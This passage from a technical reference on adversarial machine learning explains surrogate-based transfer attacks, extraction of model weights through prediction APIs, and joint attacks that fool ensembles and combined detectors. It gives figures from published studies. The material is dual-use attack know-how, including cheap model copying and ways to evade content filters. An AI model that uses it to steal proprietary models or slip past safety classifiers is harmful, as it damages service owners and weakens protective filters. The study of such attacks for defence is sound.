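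The two surrogates labelled only 81% and 67% of test digits correctly, compared with 95% for the target. In a similar test on traffic signs, adversarial inputs from a surrogate with 60% accuracy transferred about as well as those from surrogates with 71% accuracy, or better. The surrogate's architecture seems to have more than the limited effect that Papernot and colleagues describe. In a test with a budget of 0.4, success rates ranged from 43% to 76% across nine surrogates, and the most successful one had the same architecture as the target.

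Attacking digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google took only 800 queries each. Here the surrogate was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of 10,000 adversarial digits, and Google's misclassified 88.94%. Without an attack, both got about 8% wrong. Amazon's documentation indicated that its classifier was also a logistic regression, which probably made it easy to imitate.

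A surrogate's gradient can be more useful to an attacker than the target's own. Papernot and colleagues trained a digit network on FGSM inputs with a budget of 0.15, then attacked it with a budget of 0.3. FGSM fooled the network on 10% of images when it used the network's own gradient, and on 39% when it used a surrogate's. Like many defences, the training had mostly hidden the network's gradient, but the surrogate's gradient still pointed across the network's decision boundary. When they trained the network with a budget of 0.3, both attacks succeeded on only about 1% of images.

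### Recovering the exact weights

If the target returns probabilities, an attacker can sometimes solve for its weights. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, did this with logistic regression, which computes

p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b))

where w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Since ln(p/(1 − p)) equals w·x + b, every query gives one linear equation, and d features take d + 1 queries. Take the toy spam filter with four words and a threshold of 0.9. It gives an empty message a spam probability of 0.289, and ln(0.289/0.711) is −0.9, which reveals the threshold. It gives a message containing only "free" a probability of 0.525, which works out to 0.1, so the weight of "free" must be 1.0. Three more queries reveal the other three weights.

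The researchers copied two logistic regressions on Amazon's service with 650 and 1,485 queries, and two decision trees on BigML, another service, with 1,150 and 4,013. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of tests on its features. The equations don't work for trees, but the confidence value often identifies the path an input took through the tree, so the attacker can tell when changing a feature changes the path. All four copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. At BigML's 2016 prices of $0.10 to $5 per 1,000 queries, copying the larger tree would have cost between $0.40 and $20. When the confidence values were hidden, copying took up to 100 times as many queries but was still possible.

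Extracting a deep network takes more work. Most research on this assumes that the network's neurons use the ReLU function, max(0, z), which replaces negative values with zero. The output of such a network changes at a constant rate until some neuron switches on or off, and then the slope changes abruptly. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, search for these switching points and measure how much the slope changes along each input feature. Suppose a neuron computes max(0, 2x₁ + 4x₂ − 1) and the next layer multiplies the result by 3. When the neuron switches, the slope changes by 6 along x₁ and by 12 along x₂, so the attacker can infer that the second weight is twice the first. They don't need the weights' exact scale, because the next layer can make up for it. Once the attacker has the first layer, they can calculate the second layer's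 inputs and extract its weights in the same way.

The researchers used this method to recover the roughly 100,000 weights of a digit-recognition network in under an hour, with about 3 million queries, or 30 per weight. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most 0.00000003. The attack assumes that the attacker knows the architecture, can submit any input and receives scores at full precision.

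The changes in slope don't show on which side of its switching point a neuron is active. Carlini and colleagues had to try every combination of sides within a layer, which is infeasible for a layer of 256 neurons because there are 2^256 combinations. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023) found the active side of each neuron separately. They nudge the input in two opposite directions that affect one neuron strongly and the others weakly. The neuron blocks the nudge on its inactive side and passes it on to the output on its active side. About 200 such tests per neuron were usually enough. For a CIFAR-10 network with eight layers of 256 neurons and 1.2 million weights, finding the active sides took 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. The demonstration covered only this step, not the complete extraction. According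 to *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026), other researchers showed in 2026 that complete extraction from scores works on trained networks.

An attacker who sees only labels can study the decision boundary, which in a ReLU network consists of flat pieces that meet at bends. Each bend occurs where a neuron switches on or off, so it gives information about that neuron. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) presented a way to use these bends to copy a network in polynomial time. But Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, pointed out that a neuron that is almost always active causes almost no bends. Canales-Martínez and colleagues had considered such neurons harmless and found none in their trained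 networks. Ito and colleagues did find them in accurate trained networks, and showed that leaving one out makes the copy too inaccurate for the attack to continue. The number of queries needed to observe such a neuron switching off can grow exponentially with depth, so Ito and colleagues infer its weights from neurons in the next layer.

In their 2026 paper, the same three researchers were the first to completely extract trained deep networks using only the labels they returned. The networks classified digits or pictures of clothing and had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. Each copy agreed with its original on more than 98% of 100,000 random noise inputs, but agreement on real images could be higher or lower. Two other papers from September 2026, *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture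 and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, deal with attackers who don't know the target's architecture.

These targets are far smaller than an ordinary image classifier. ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, so at 30 queries per weight, extracting them would take about 750 million queries. An attacker who only wants to fool the classifier has little reason to make that many queries for an exact copy when a rough one may be enough.

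### Spreading the cost over many attacks

The table shows what it took to copy some of these models.

| Target | Output used | Queries | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two logistic regressions on Amazon | Probabilities | 650 and 1,485 | A copy that matches on every input tested |
| Two decision trees on BigML | Labels and confidence values | 1,150 and 4,013 | A copy that matches on every input tested |
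| Digit network with 100,000 weights | Full-precision scores | About 3 million | Nearly exact weights |
| Digit classifiers on Amazon and Google | Labels | 800 each | A surrogate whose adversarial digits fool the target 96% and 89% of the time |
| Digit network on MetaMind | Labels | 9,600 | A surrogate whose adversarial digits fool the target 84% of the time |

If a direct attack takes 100 queries per input, a surrogate that takes 800 queries to build saves queries after eight inputs, and an exact copy that takes 3 million saves them after 30,000. The attack on Amazon's classifier used one query for every 12 misclassified images over all 10,000 digits, far fewer than any direct attack could manage.

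Copying also helps if the attacker needs to limit flagged queries. An attacker can train a surrogate for a content filter by querying the filter with mostly harmless images, although learning where the boundary lies will still require some that it flags. A detector that looks for similar queries could be a bigger obstacle, because step 3 of Papernot and colleagues' method produces altered versions of earlier images.

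The copy is also accurate only until the owner retrains the target. An attacker with the exact weights would then have to obtain a new exact copy or rely on the old one being close enough.

### Attacking without queries

An attacker who downloads a public model or trains one on public data may not need to query the target. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks* (2016), using five ImageNet networks and 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. For each network, they altered every photograph over 100 gradient steps to make that network give any wrong answer, then ran the altered photographs through the other four. The table shows the share of altered photographs that each network still classified correctly.

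| Network attacked | ResNet-152 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 0% | 13% | 18% | 19% | 11% |
| ResNet-101 | 19% | 0% | 21% | 21% | 12% |
| ResNet-50 | 23% | 20% | 0% | 21% | 18% |
| VGG-16 | 22% | 17% | 17% | 0% | 5% |
| GoogLeNet | 39% | 38% | 34% | 19% | 0% |

Between 61% and 95% of the photographs transferred. They didn't necessarily transfer better between models of similar design. Photographs altered to fool VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 slightly more often than those altered to fool the two larger ResNets did.

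This success required large changes, averaging about 23 brightness levels out of 255 (as a root mean square). On a 224-by-224 photograph, that gives an L2 norm of about 35, compared with 7.3 for the label-only attack LGC after 1,000 queries. Liu and colleagues could fool the network they were attacking with changes of less than 2 levels, but these rarely fooled other networks. So in 2016 an attacker could avoid queries by making the perturbation several times as large.

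Targeted attacks, which alter a photograph to produce one chosen label, almost never transferred to other networks. They succeeded every time on the network the researchers attacked, but the other networks gave the chosen label for at most 4% of the photographs. Making larger changes to the photographs didn't help.

### Why adversarial inputs transfer

While studying why adversarial examples transfer, Liu and colleagues found that different networks' decision boundaries were much more alike than their gradients, which were nearly perpendicular to each other. They took one photograph and plotted each network's answers on a plane, with VGG-16's gradient as one axis and a random direction as the other. In all five networks, the region with the correct answer had a similar shape, and it ended sooner along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction. A gradient describes only the slope at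 the original photograph, so two networks can have different gradients there and still switch to a wrong answer at about the same distance.

The plots also suggest why small and targeted perturbations transfer badly. VGG-16 had a small hole inside its correct region that the other networks didn't have, and an input that lands in such a hole fools only one network. Far from the photograph, the networks gave different wrong labels, which is enough for an untargeted attack, but a targeted attack transfers only if both networks give the chosen label. Each network's plot contained at most 21 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels.

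Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how far apart the decision boundaries of different models are. For one pair of digit classifiers, the average L2 distance from an input to the first network's boundary, in the adversarial direction, was 1.64, and the second network's boundary was 0.32 from the first. A perturbation slightly longer than the minimum needed to fool the first network would therefore usually fool both. Adversarial training of the second network increased the gap to 0.63, still well within the attack's limit of 5 on perturbation size.

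They also counted the independent directions that lead to a wrong answer. If the boundary is flat and the attacker can use a perturbation k times as long as the shortest one that reaches it, the largest number of mutually perpendicular directions that reach the boundary is k², rounded down and limited to the number of features. At five times the shortest length, there are up to 25 such directions. Allowing longer perturbations therefore gives the attacker many more directions to try, and more chances that one of them also fools the target.

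Tramèr and colleagues tested two fully connected networks that classify digits, in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer. They found an average of 44 perpendicular directions that fooled the first network, 25 of which also fooled the second. Random mixtures of these directions fooled the second network 89% of the time. Two convolutional networks, the more usual design for images, shared only about two directions out of 15. The perturbation budget of 5 corresponds to about 46 brightness levels per pixel, so even the 25 shared directions don't show that networks share many almost invisible perturbations.

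Some perturbations work without a surrogate model. To attack models that distinguish 3s from 7s, the researchers subtracted the average image of one class from the average of the other and shifted each digit along the difference, towards the wrong class. With an L2 budget of 4, this lowered a linear model's accuracy from 98% to 39%, a fully connected network's from 99% to 43% and a convolutional network's from nearly 100% to 76%. On a set of Android apps, a linear malware detector and a neural network were both over 94% accurate, but changing fewer than 10 of 1,000 features on average lowered their accuracy to 65% and 72% respectively. Accurate models of the same data have to use some of the same differences between the classes, so an attacker who knows those differences knows something about every such model.

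Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many of these differences are real patterns that people don't notice. They perturbed photographs until a network gave them the wrong class, relabelled them with that class, and trained a new network on the result. Nearly every label looked wrong to a person, yet the new network classified ordinary photographs far better than chance. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that help predict the class, even though they are easy to change. Two networks trained on similar data will probably both learn these patterns, in which case an attacker who changes them fools both. Consistent with this, adversarial inputs transferred best to the network designs that learned most from the relabelled photographs.

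Adversarial inputs don't always transfer between models. Tramèr and colleagues showed this by adding two special pixels to the middle of each image of a 3 or a 7. In a 7, the two pixels were both positive or both negative, and in a 3, they had opposite signs. A quadratic model can identify the digit by multiplying the two values, but a linear model can't use the pixels because neither predicts the digit on its own. Both models remained easy to fool, the linear one by ordinary FGSM-style changes to the digit and the quadratic one by changing the signs of the special pixels. Neither change fooled the other model, so an attacker had to combine them to fool both. Before the researchers added the pixels, more than 60% of adversarial inputs had transferred between the two kinds of model.

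### What more surrogates buy

A perturbation that fools several surrogates is less likely to rely on a quirk of one of them. Liu and colleagues attacked four of their five networks together, by following the gradient of the four networks' averaged probabilities, and tested the results on the fifth. In targeted attacks, which changed the photographs by about 30 brightness levels, the fifth network gave the chosen label for 11% to 46% of them, compared with at most 4% with one surrogate. Untargeted attacks, with changes of about 17 levels, left the fifth network at most 6% accurate. Extra surrogates can therefore make attacks fail less often and allow smaller perturbations.

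The photographs also fooled Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service, though the researchers knew nothing about its model or training data. When the targeted photographs were built with one surrogate, Clarifai gave 57% of them labels unrelated to the picture, and 2% a label close to the one the researchers had chosen. With four surrogates, the figures were 76% and 18%. The researchers judged the labels by eye and used 100 photographs for each test.

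A perturbation that fits a few surrogates may fail on a new network, just as a classifier that fits a few training images may fail on new ones. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, cite a result that adding surrogates lowers an upper bound on this kind of error. In their own tests, success rose with the number of surrogates but levelled off as that number approached 20. Adding another surrogate helps little if it has the same weaknesses as the rest.

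A few queries to the target can rescue many of the attacks that fail by transfer alone. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, Cai, Song and colleagues (2022) give each of 20 surrogates a weight and run PGD on the weighted sum of their losses. They start with equal weights and query the target with the resulting image. If the attack fails, they make two new versions of the image, one with a higher weight for one surrogate and one with a lower weight. They query the target with both, keep the version that does better, and move on to the next surrogate. The attacker therefore searches over only 20 weights instead of 150,528 colour values.

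With an L-infinity budget of 16 brightness levels, this gave the following results for targeted attacks on ImageNet networks:

| Target | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 95.9% | 3.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.4% | 1.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 99.7% | 1.8 |

The two strongest earlier methods in the comparison needed 70 to 101 queries and succeeded less often. On VGG-19, the first query succeeded on 54% of images through transfer alone. However, the surrogates included at least one model closely related to each of these targets, such as VGG-16 for VGG-19. An attacker who can't find similar models would probably succeed less often.

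The attack also works with labels alone. Cai and colleagues ran the search against VGG-19, saved the images it tried, and sent them one after another to six other networks. Five of the six networks gave the chosen label for almost every image. GuidedRay, which uses no surrogates, succeeded on only 40% of ImageNet photographs with up to 5,000 queries and about three times the budget. The number of queries falls from thousands to a handful mostly because of what the attacker already knows about similar models.

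This requires computation by the attacker. On a 2018 graphics card, the RTX 2080 Ti, preparing one query took 2.4 seconds with four surrogates and 18 seconds with 20. Three queries take less than a minute, so attacking a single image takes little computation, but attacking a million would take a lot.

Yang and colleagues found a way to use many surrogates for less. Instead of attacking all 20 at every step, they pick four at random each time. Over ten steps, this uses an average of about 18 different surrogates, but only 40 gradient computations instead of 200. They tested untargeted attacks on eight targets, with a budget of 16 levels and no queries:

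| Surrogates | Gradient computations per image | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| The same four at every step | 40 | 72.6% |
| Four picked at random at every step | 40 | 88.4% |
| All 20 at every step | 200 | 93.2% |

The gain depends on the attack. With a method that averages gradients from 20 slightly altered copies of the image, the same three choices gave 92.9%, 95.9% and 97.6%. That method needs at least 20 times as many gradient computations, so random selection is most useful to an attacker who wants to limit computation.

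### Where transfer still fails

Even with many surrogates, attacks transfer less well to networks that differ from most of them. The sixth network in Cai and colleagues' label-only test was a large vision transformer, while nearly all the surrogates had a different design. The first query succeeded on 18% of images, and further queries raised this only to 63%. In Yang and colleagues' tests, all the surrogates were convolutional. Attacks using four fixed surrogates succeeded on about 90% of images against convolutional targets but on only 52% and 55% against two transformers. Picking four surrogates at random at every step raised the transformer figures to 79% and 77%, so part of the weakness came from using too few surrogates.

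Adversarial training can also block attacks made with ordinary surrogates. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 network designs adversarially and compared them with ordinary versions. For their main test, they used both versions of four small designs to alter 2,000 ImageNet photographs, then tested larger networks on the altered photographs. The attacks were untargeted and could change each pixel value by up to 16 levels. The table shows the larger networks' accuracy under attack.

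| Surrogate | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |

The adversarially trained targets were right on 48% of photographs when the attacker used ordinary surrogates, but on only 13% when the surrogates were adversarially trained too. An attacker who tried only ordinary surrogates might therefore overestimate how well adversarial training protects against transfer. The targets, especially the adversarially trained ones, would have got some of these photographs wrong without any attack, so these figures don't measure exactly how often the attacks succeeded. The comparison between surrogates is still fair, because each column uses the same targets and photographs.

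Awad and colleagues think that adversarial training leads different networks to rely on similar features, and so to share the weaknesses that remain. The pattern held between convolutional networks and transformers in both directions. The best surrogate for either kind of target was adversarially trained, and the researchers made all of their adversarially trained surrogates public.

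## How does the cost grow when the attacker knows every model?

A defender can run several models side by side and distrust any input on which they disagree. An attacker who has the weights of every model then needs a single input that fools them all. Finding that input can take more computation than fooling one model, and the perturbation usually has to be larger.

### One perturbation, several gradients

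In a joint attack, the attacker gives each of the k models a weight pᵢ and looks for the perturbation δ that solves

maximise p₁L₁(x + δ, y) + … + p_kL_k(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where Lᵢ is the loss of model i. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the attacker can run PGD as usual, but each step now takes k gradient computations instead of one. If PGD takes 60 gradients per image against one model, it takes 600 against ten. The attacker can compute the ten gradients in parallel, so the attack need not take any longer. The defender also pays for the extra models, and pays on every input, whether or not anyone is attacking.

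The attacker doesn't always need all k gradients. Yang and colleagues' attack on 20 surrogates used four picked at random at each step. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2017 contest organised by Google Brain, in which Sangxia Huang's attack came second. Undefended networks usually gave a wrong answer after three or four steps, while adversarially trained ones took longer, so Huang left the undefended networks out of the later steps.

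### Summing losses, averaging outputs or attacking the strongest model

Suppose three models each classify an image correctly with a margin of 1. One perturbation changes the margins to −4, 1 and 1, and another changes all three to −0.1. Only the second fools every model. The attacker's choice between them depends on how they combine the models:

| What the attacker tries to lower | Margins −4, 1, 1 | Margins −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | Preferred perturbation |
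|---|---|---|---|
| Average margin | −0.67 | −0.1 | The first |
| Sum of the positive margins | 2 | 0 | The second |
| Largest margin | 1 | −0.1 | The second |

Averaging the models' outputs turns them into one large model, which the attacker can fool by pushing a single member's output very far. A second problem is that a model already giving a wrong answer still contributes to the gradient of the average, which pulls the search away from perturbations that would fool the rest (Perdomo and Singer, 2019, *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*).

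Summing the losses avoids both problems only if each loss stops changing once its model is wrong. The usual loss keeps growing, so an attacker can raise the sum by making one model more and more wrong. Perdomo and Singer use a margin loss cut off at zero. Each model stops contributing to the gradient when it gives a wrong answer, and contributes again if a later step makes it right.

The third approach minimises the worst case by always working on the model with the largest remaining margin. Each step takes k forward passes to find that model, but only one gradient. On neural networks, the search may jump back and forth between models, since a step that fools one can undo progress on another.

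Averaging the outputs of several models works well when the attacker doesn't know the target. The team that won the 2017 contest averaged the scores of eight networks, and Huang averaged the losses of seven. Their attacks fooled the other teams' defences 78.2% and 77.7% of the time, respectively. The two attacks differed in other ways too, but the choice between averaging scores and averaging losses evidently didn't decide the contest.

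Kurakin and colleagues also give Huang's success rates on five of the seven networks used to build the attack. The rates ranged from 83.7% to 96.7% with changes of up to 16 brightness levels. From these rates alone, the share of images that fooled all five networks could be anywhere from 53%, if no image failed on more than one network, to 84%, if the failures overlapped as much as possible.

### How much larger the perturbation has to be

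For example, an attacker might face two linear models that classify inputs with two features. One model uses only the first feature, and the other uses only the second. If the input is at a distance of 1 from each model's decision boundary, the attacker can reach one boundary by changing one feature by 1. Reaching both requires changing both features by 1, and the L2 norm of that change is √2, or about 1.41.

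The same reasoning works for any number of linear models. The derivation below is this reference's own, not a published result. Suppose there are k two-class models, each with a weight vector wᵢ of length 1 that points towards the correct class. The input has the same margin m on all of them, and the cosine of the angle between any two weight vectors is ρ.

1. A perturbation δ brings the input to every boundary, or past it, if wᵢ·δ ≤ −m for every model.
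2. Let S be the sum of the weight vectors. Adding up the k conditions gives S·δ ≤ −km.
3. A dot product can't be larger in size than the product of the two lengths, so δ must have a length of at least km/‖S‖.
4. The squared length of S is k + k(k − 1)ρ, because each vector contributes 1 with itself and ρ with each of the others.
5. The smallest possible L2 norm is therefore m·√(k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)).

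A perturbation in the direction of −S achieves this minimum. S has the same dot product with every weight vector, so an input moved in that direction reaches all k boundaries at once.

| Number of models | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00m | 1.00m | 1.00m | 1.00m |
| 2 | 1.41m | 1.38m | 1.26m | 1.15m |
| 5 | 2.24m | 2.04m | 1.58m | 1.29m |
| 10 | 3.16m | 2.63m | 1.75m | 1.35m |
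| 100 | 10.00m | 4.10m | 1.97m | 1.41m |
| No limit | No limit | 4.47m | 2.00m | 1.41m |

If the models' weight vectors are perpendicular, the size of the perturbation needed to fool them all grows with the square root of the number of models. If the cosine between each pair of vectors, ρ, is positive, the size never exceeds m/√ρ, however many models the defender adds. Two models would have a cosine of roughly 0.25 if each saw a random quarter of the pixels and they gave the shared pixels the same weights. Even then, going from one model to ten increases the perturbation by only 75%, and going from ten to a hundred increases it by another 12%.

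Defenders who train ensembles for diversity are in effect trying to lower ρ, which can in principle be negative. At ρ = −1/(k − 1), the weight vectors sum to zero, and no perturbation can fool all the models. But the sum of their scores would then be the same for every input, so the models could never all be right on inputs from both classes.

The growth also depends on the norm. In the two-feature example, reaching both boundaries takes an L-infinity change of 1, the same as reaching one. Adding linear models that share no features therefore doesn't increase the L-infinity change the attacker needs. If perpendicular models instead use all the features, with weights of equal size, the required change grows at least as fast as √k.

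Neural networks are not linear, so the gradients at the original image may be a poor guide to how large a perturbation the attacker needs. Liu and colleagues' ImageNet networks had nearly perpendicular gradients, which would suggest that the perturbation grows roughly as √k, but their decision boundaries were much more alike. Tramèr and colleagues' distances for two networks that classify digits imply that fooling both takes a perturbation at most about 20% longer than fooling the first. For two linear models, the formula gives 41% if their gradients are perpendicular and 20% if the cosine between them is 0.4.

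The formula also assumes equal margins. If one model is much more robust than the others, the perturbation that fools it may fool the rest without being made any larger.

### Five ImageNet networks at once

Perdomo and Singer measured how well joint attacks work on known networks. They downloaded five undefended ImageNet classifiers and picked 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. They limited each perturbation to an L2 norm of 0.8, which is about half a brightness level per colour value for photographs of the size they used.

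They treat the attack as a game in which the defender picks one of the models and the attacker picks a perturbation without knowing which. The attacker's best strategy may be to choose at random among several perturbations, each of which fools a different set of models. To find these perturbations, the attacker repeats three steps:

1. Run PGD on the weighted sum of losses, starting with equal weights.
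2. Lower the weight of the models that the resulting perturbation fools, so that the others count for more.
3. Save the perturbation and return to step 1 with the new weights.

After 30 rounds, the attacker picked one of the 30 saved perturbations at random. Each round had 40 steps, and each step computed one gradient for each of five networks. That made 200 gradient computations per round and 6,000 per image for the full attack.

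| Attack | Average accuracy of the five networks | Accuracy of the best network |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation built for one network | 70.2% | 99% |
| Attack on the averaged scores | 26.2% | 55% |
| Weighted sum of losses, one round | 16.2% | 36% |
| Randomised attack, 30 rounds | 15.1% | 24.2% |

The best network is chosen separately for each photograph, so when the attacker uses a single perturbation, the last column shows the share of photographs that at least one network still classified correctly. Attacking the averaged scores fooled all five networks on 45% of photographs, and using the weighted sum fooled all five on 64%. A perturbation built for one network fooled all five on only 1%.

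The 24.2% for the randomised attack is instead the chance that the most resistant of the five networks gives the right answer when the attacker draws a perturbation at random. This figure is relevant if the defender will use only one of the five. It doesn't imply that a single input fooled all five on 76% of photographs, and an attacker who needs one input to fool all five gains nothing from choosing at random.

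The comparison is somewhat unfair to the averaged attack, which took five steps by default, while the weighted sum took 40. Perdomo and Singer tried neighbouring settings and reported the best result. Their test on linear digit classifiers, whose optimal attacks they could calculate exactly, suggests that the number of steps doesn't fully explain the difference. They trained five classifiers to distinguish the digits 0, 1 and 2, giving each classifier a random quarter of the pixels. With an L2 budget of 1.3, at least one classifier was still right on 55% of images after the optimal attack on the average, and on 30% after the optimal single perturbation. The randomised attack reduced the best classifier's accuracy to 16.8%.

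To get down to a similar level, the single perturbation needed a budget of 1.57, and the attack on the average needed 2.1. Perturbations built for one classifier never reached that level, even with an L2 norm of 40, which is more than the 28 produced by turning every pixel of such an image from black to white. Most of the change fell on pixels that the other classifiers ignored.

### Combining weak defences

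Combining models helps a defender less if the same perturbation tends to get past each of them. In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), He, Wei and colleagues tested three combined defences against an adaptive attacker with white-box access. They used Carlini and Wagner's attack, which succeeded on at least 99% of images in every test with a reported success rate.

In one test, He and colleagues combined three detectors, each built by a different group to recognise adversarial inputs to a CIFAR-10 classifier. The system rejected an image if any detector flagged it. They attacked the highest of the three detectors' scores, a worst-case objective. To do this, they added an eleventh class, "adversarial", to the classifier's ten and gave it the top score whenever any detector flagged the image. A targeted attack aimed at one of the ten ordinary classes then had to fool the classifier and all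 three detectors.

The attack needed an average distortion (L2 norm) of 0.11 without detectors and 0.18 with all three, an increase of about 60%, and the change was still invisible. He et al. write in their introduction that this is only slightly more than fooling the strongest single detector takes. They give no distortion for a single detector, so the size of the difference is unclear.

Their transfer results show why the combination added little. The table gives the share of inputs built to evade one detector that also evaded another.

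| Built to evade | Evaded Gong's detector | Evaded Metzen's detector | Evaded Feinman's detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong's detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen's detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman's detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Feinman's detector added almost no protection, because inputs that evaded either of the other two nearly always evaded it too. Gong's and Metzen's detectors each caught about half of the inputs built to evade the other, but an attacker who searched for inputs that evaded both needed only a somewhat larger perturbation than for one alone.

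The other two defences had parts that their designers had meant to work together. One, feature squeezing, runs the classifier on the original image, on a copy with fewer colours and on a smoothed copy, and rejects the image if the answers differ too much. The other uses a general digit classifier and 20 specialists, each trained on only some of the ten digits. He and colleagues measured these average L2 norms:

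| Defence | Data | Compared with | Norm for the comparison | Norm for the combination | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Digits | Colour reduction alone | 3.86 | 4.76 | +23% |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | Colour reduction alone | 0.945 | 0.601 | −36% |
| General classifier and specialists | Digits | One general classifier | 3.65 | 3.87 | +6% |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | No detector | 0.11 | 0.18 | +60% |

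The fall on CIFAR-10 is odd, because an image that gets past all of feature squeezing should normally get past colour reduction too. The attack on colour reduction alone was probably far from the best possible. Rounding colours leaves no gradient to follow, so that attack relied on trying many random starting points. All these figures are the smallest perturbations that one attack found, so the true minimum may be lower.

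The 6% increase is strikingly small for so many networks. Because exactly ten specialists can name any given digit, the attacker had to make 11 networks agree on the same wrong answer with very high confidence. In the linear formula, a 6% larger perturbation for 11 models corresponds to a cosine of about 0.88. The specialists apparently learned in much the same way even though they learned different sets of digits.

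### Is the joint attack a hard problem?

The attacks above don't always find the best joint perturbation. For linear models, Perdomo and Singer's exact method finds it by checking every combination of labels the models could output. With n models and C classes there are Cⁿ combinations, so five models with three classes give 243. The inputs that produce any one combination form a convex region, and standard methods quickly find the point in that region closest to the original input. If the number of models is fixed, the calculation takes polynomial time, but a hundred two-class models would give about 10³⁰ regions to check.

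Perdomo and Singer proved that a version of the problem is NP-complete when the number of models can grow. Their proof uses Subset Sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to exactly B. They take n perpendicular linear models and an input that lies on all n boundaries, so a tiny perturbation can fool any chosen set of models. The defender uses model i with probability pᵢ. To make the defender wrong with probability exactly B, the attacker must find a set of models whose probabilities add up to B.

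Few attackers want an error rate of exactly B. In the same construction, an attacker who wants as many errors as possible can fool all n models with one small step. More generally, fooling every two-class linear model in a set is easy if the budget allows it. The inputs that fool all of them form a convex region, and Perdomo and Singer prove that gradient descent on the summed losses gets as close to that region as the attacker likes.

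Their argument can be adapted to the worst-case objective (again, this reference's own calculation). If the models have equal margins and the budget is 10% above the minimum given by the cosine formula, gradient descent on the largest margin needs at most about 121·k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) steps. For ten models, the limit is 1,210 steps if they are perpendicular and about 370 at a cosine of 0.25. Each step takes ten forward passes and one gradient.

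The budget may also be large enough to fool each model separately but too small to fool them all at once. In the two-feature example, a budget of 1.2 is enough for either model but not for both, which contradicts Perdomo and Singer's statement that a budget above the largest single-model margin guarantees success against all the models. The hard part is then deciding which models to give up on. Choosing the largest set of linear models that one perturbation can fool is NP-hard, because it includes an older geometry problem, finding the half of a sphere that contains the most points from a given set.

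NP-hardness concerns the worst case. A polynomial-time method that solved every instance would also give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP, which most researchers think is impossible. Particular instances can still be easy. In the Subset Sum construction, if all the probabilities are whole percentages, the attacker only needs to track which of 101 possible totals can be reached. The construction is hard only when the probabilities have many digits.

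NP-hardness by itself also doesn't mean that the worst case takes exponential time. That inference usually relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refuted in October 2026. According to *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026), a 3-SAT problem with n variables and a proportional number of clauses can be solved in time 2^O(n/√log n), which is slightly less than exponential.

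The speed-up has no practical effect on attackers for now. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this kind bring no gain on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables, far more than any computer could store. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) notes that the speed-up carries over only to NP-hard problems that can be translated into 3-SAT without growing too much.

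A weaker hypothesis may replace the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) consider it still plausible that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any constant ε above zero. If so, choosing which of a very large number of models to fool could still take far longer than polynomial time in the worst case. But an attacker facing five or ten two-class linear models can check all 32 or 1,024 combinations.

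### How many models could one input fool?

Fort (2023), in *Multi-attacks*, studied a related problem with one model and many images. The attacker picks a target class for each image and looks for a single perturbation that, when added to every image, makes the model assign each one to its target class. The method is the same as for several models, except that the attacker sums the losses over images instead of over models. Against an ImageNet ResNet-50, the attack succeeded on every image in batches of up to about 160 after 200 steps. The perturbations were large compared with the usual budget of eight brightness levels.

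Fort used this to estimate how many separate regions that the model classifies confidently surround an image. Suppose there are N regions within reach and C classes, and the class of each region is effectively random. If a perturbation moves each of n images into some region, the chance that they all get their chosen classes is 1/Cⁿ. The attacker can expect to succeed if N is at least Cⁿ, which is 10³⁰⁰ regions for 1,000 classes and 100 images. Fort presents this as a toy model that gives only a rough order of magnitude, but a defender could not find that many regions one by one and correct them in training.

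The same count can be applied to one image and many models, although this is an inference that Fort didn't test. If the answers of k models around an image were unrelated, one in every Cᵏ regions would give the chosen class on all of them. One perturbation can redirect over a hundred images, so one input could then fool about that many models. Real models share weaknesses, so they should agree on a wrong class more often than this assumes. An untargeted attack has even more regions to choose from.

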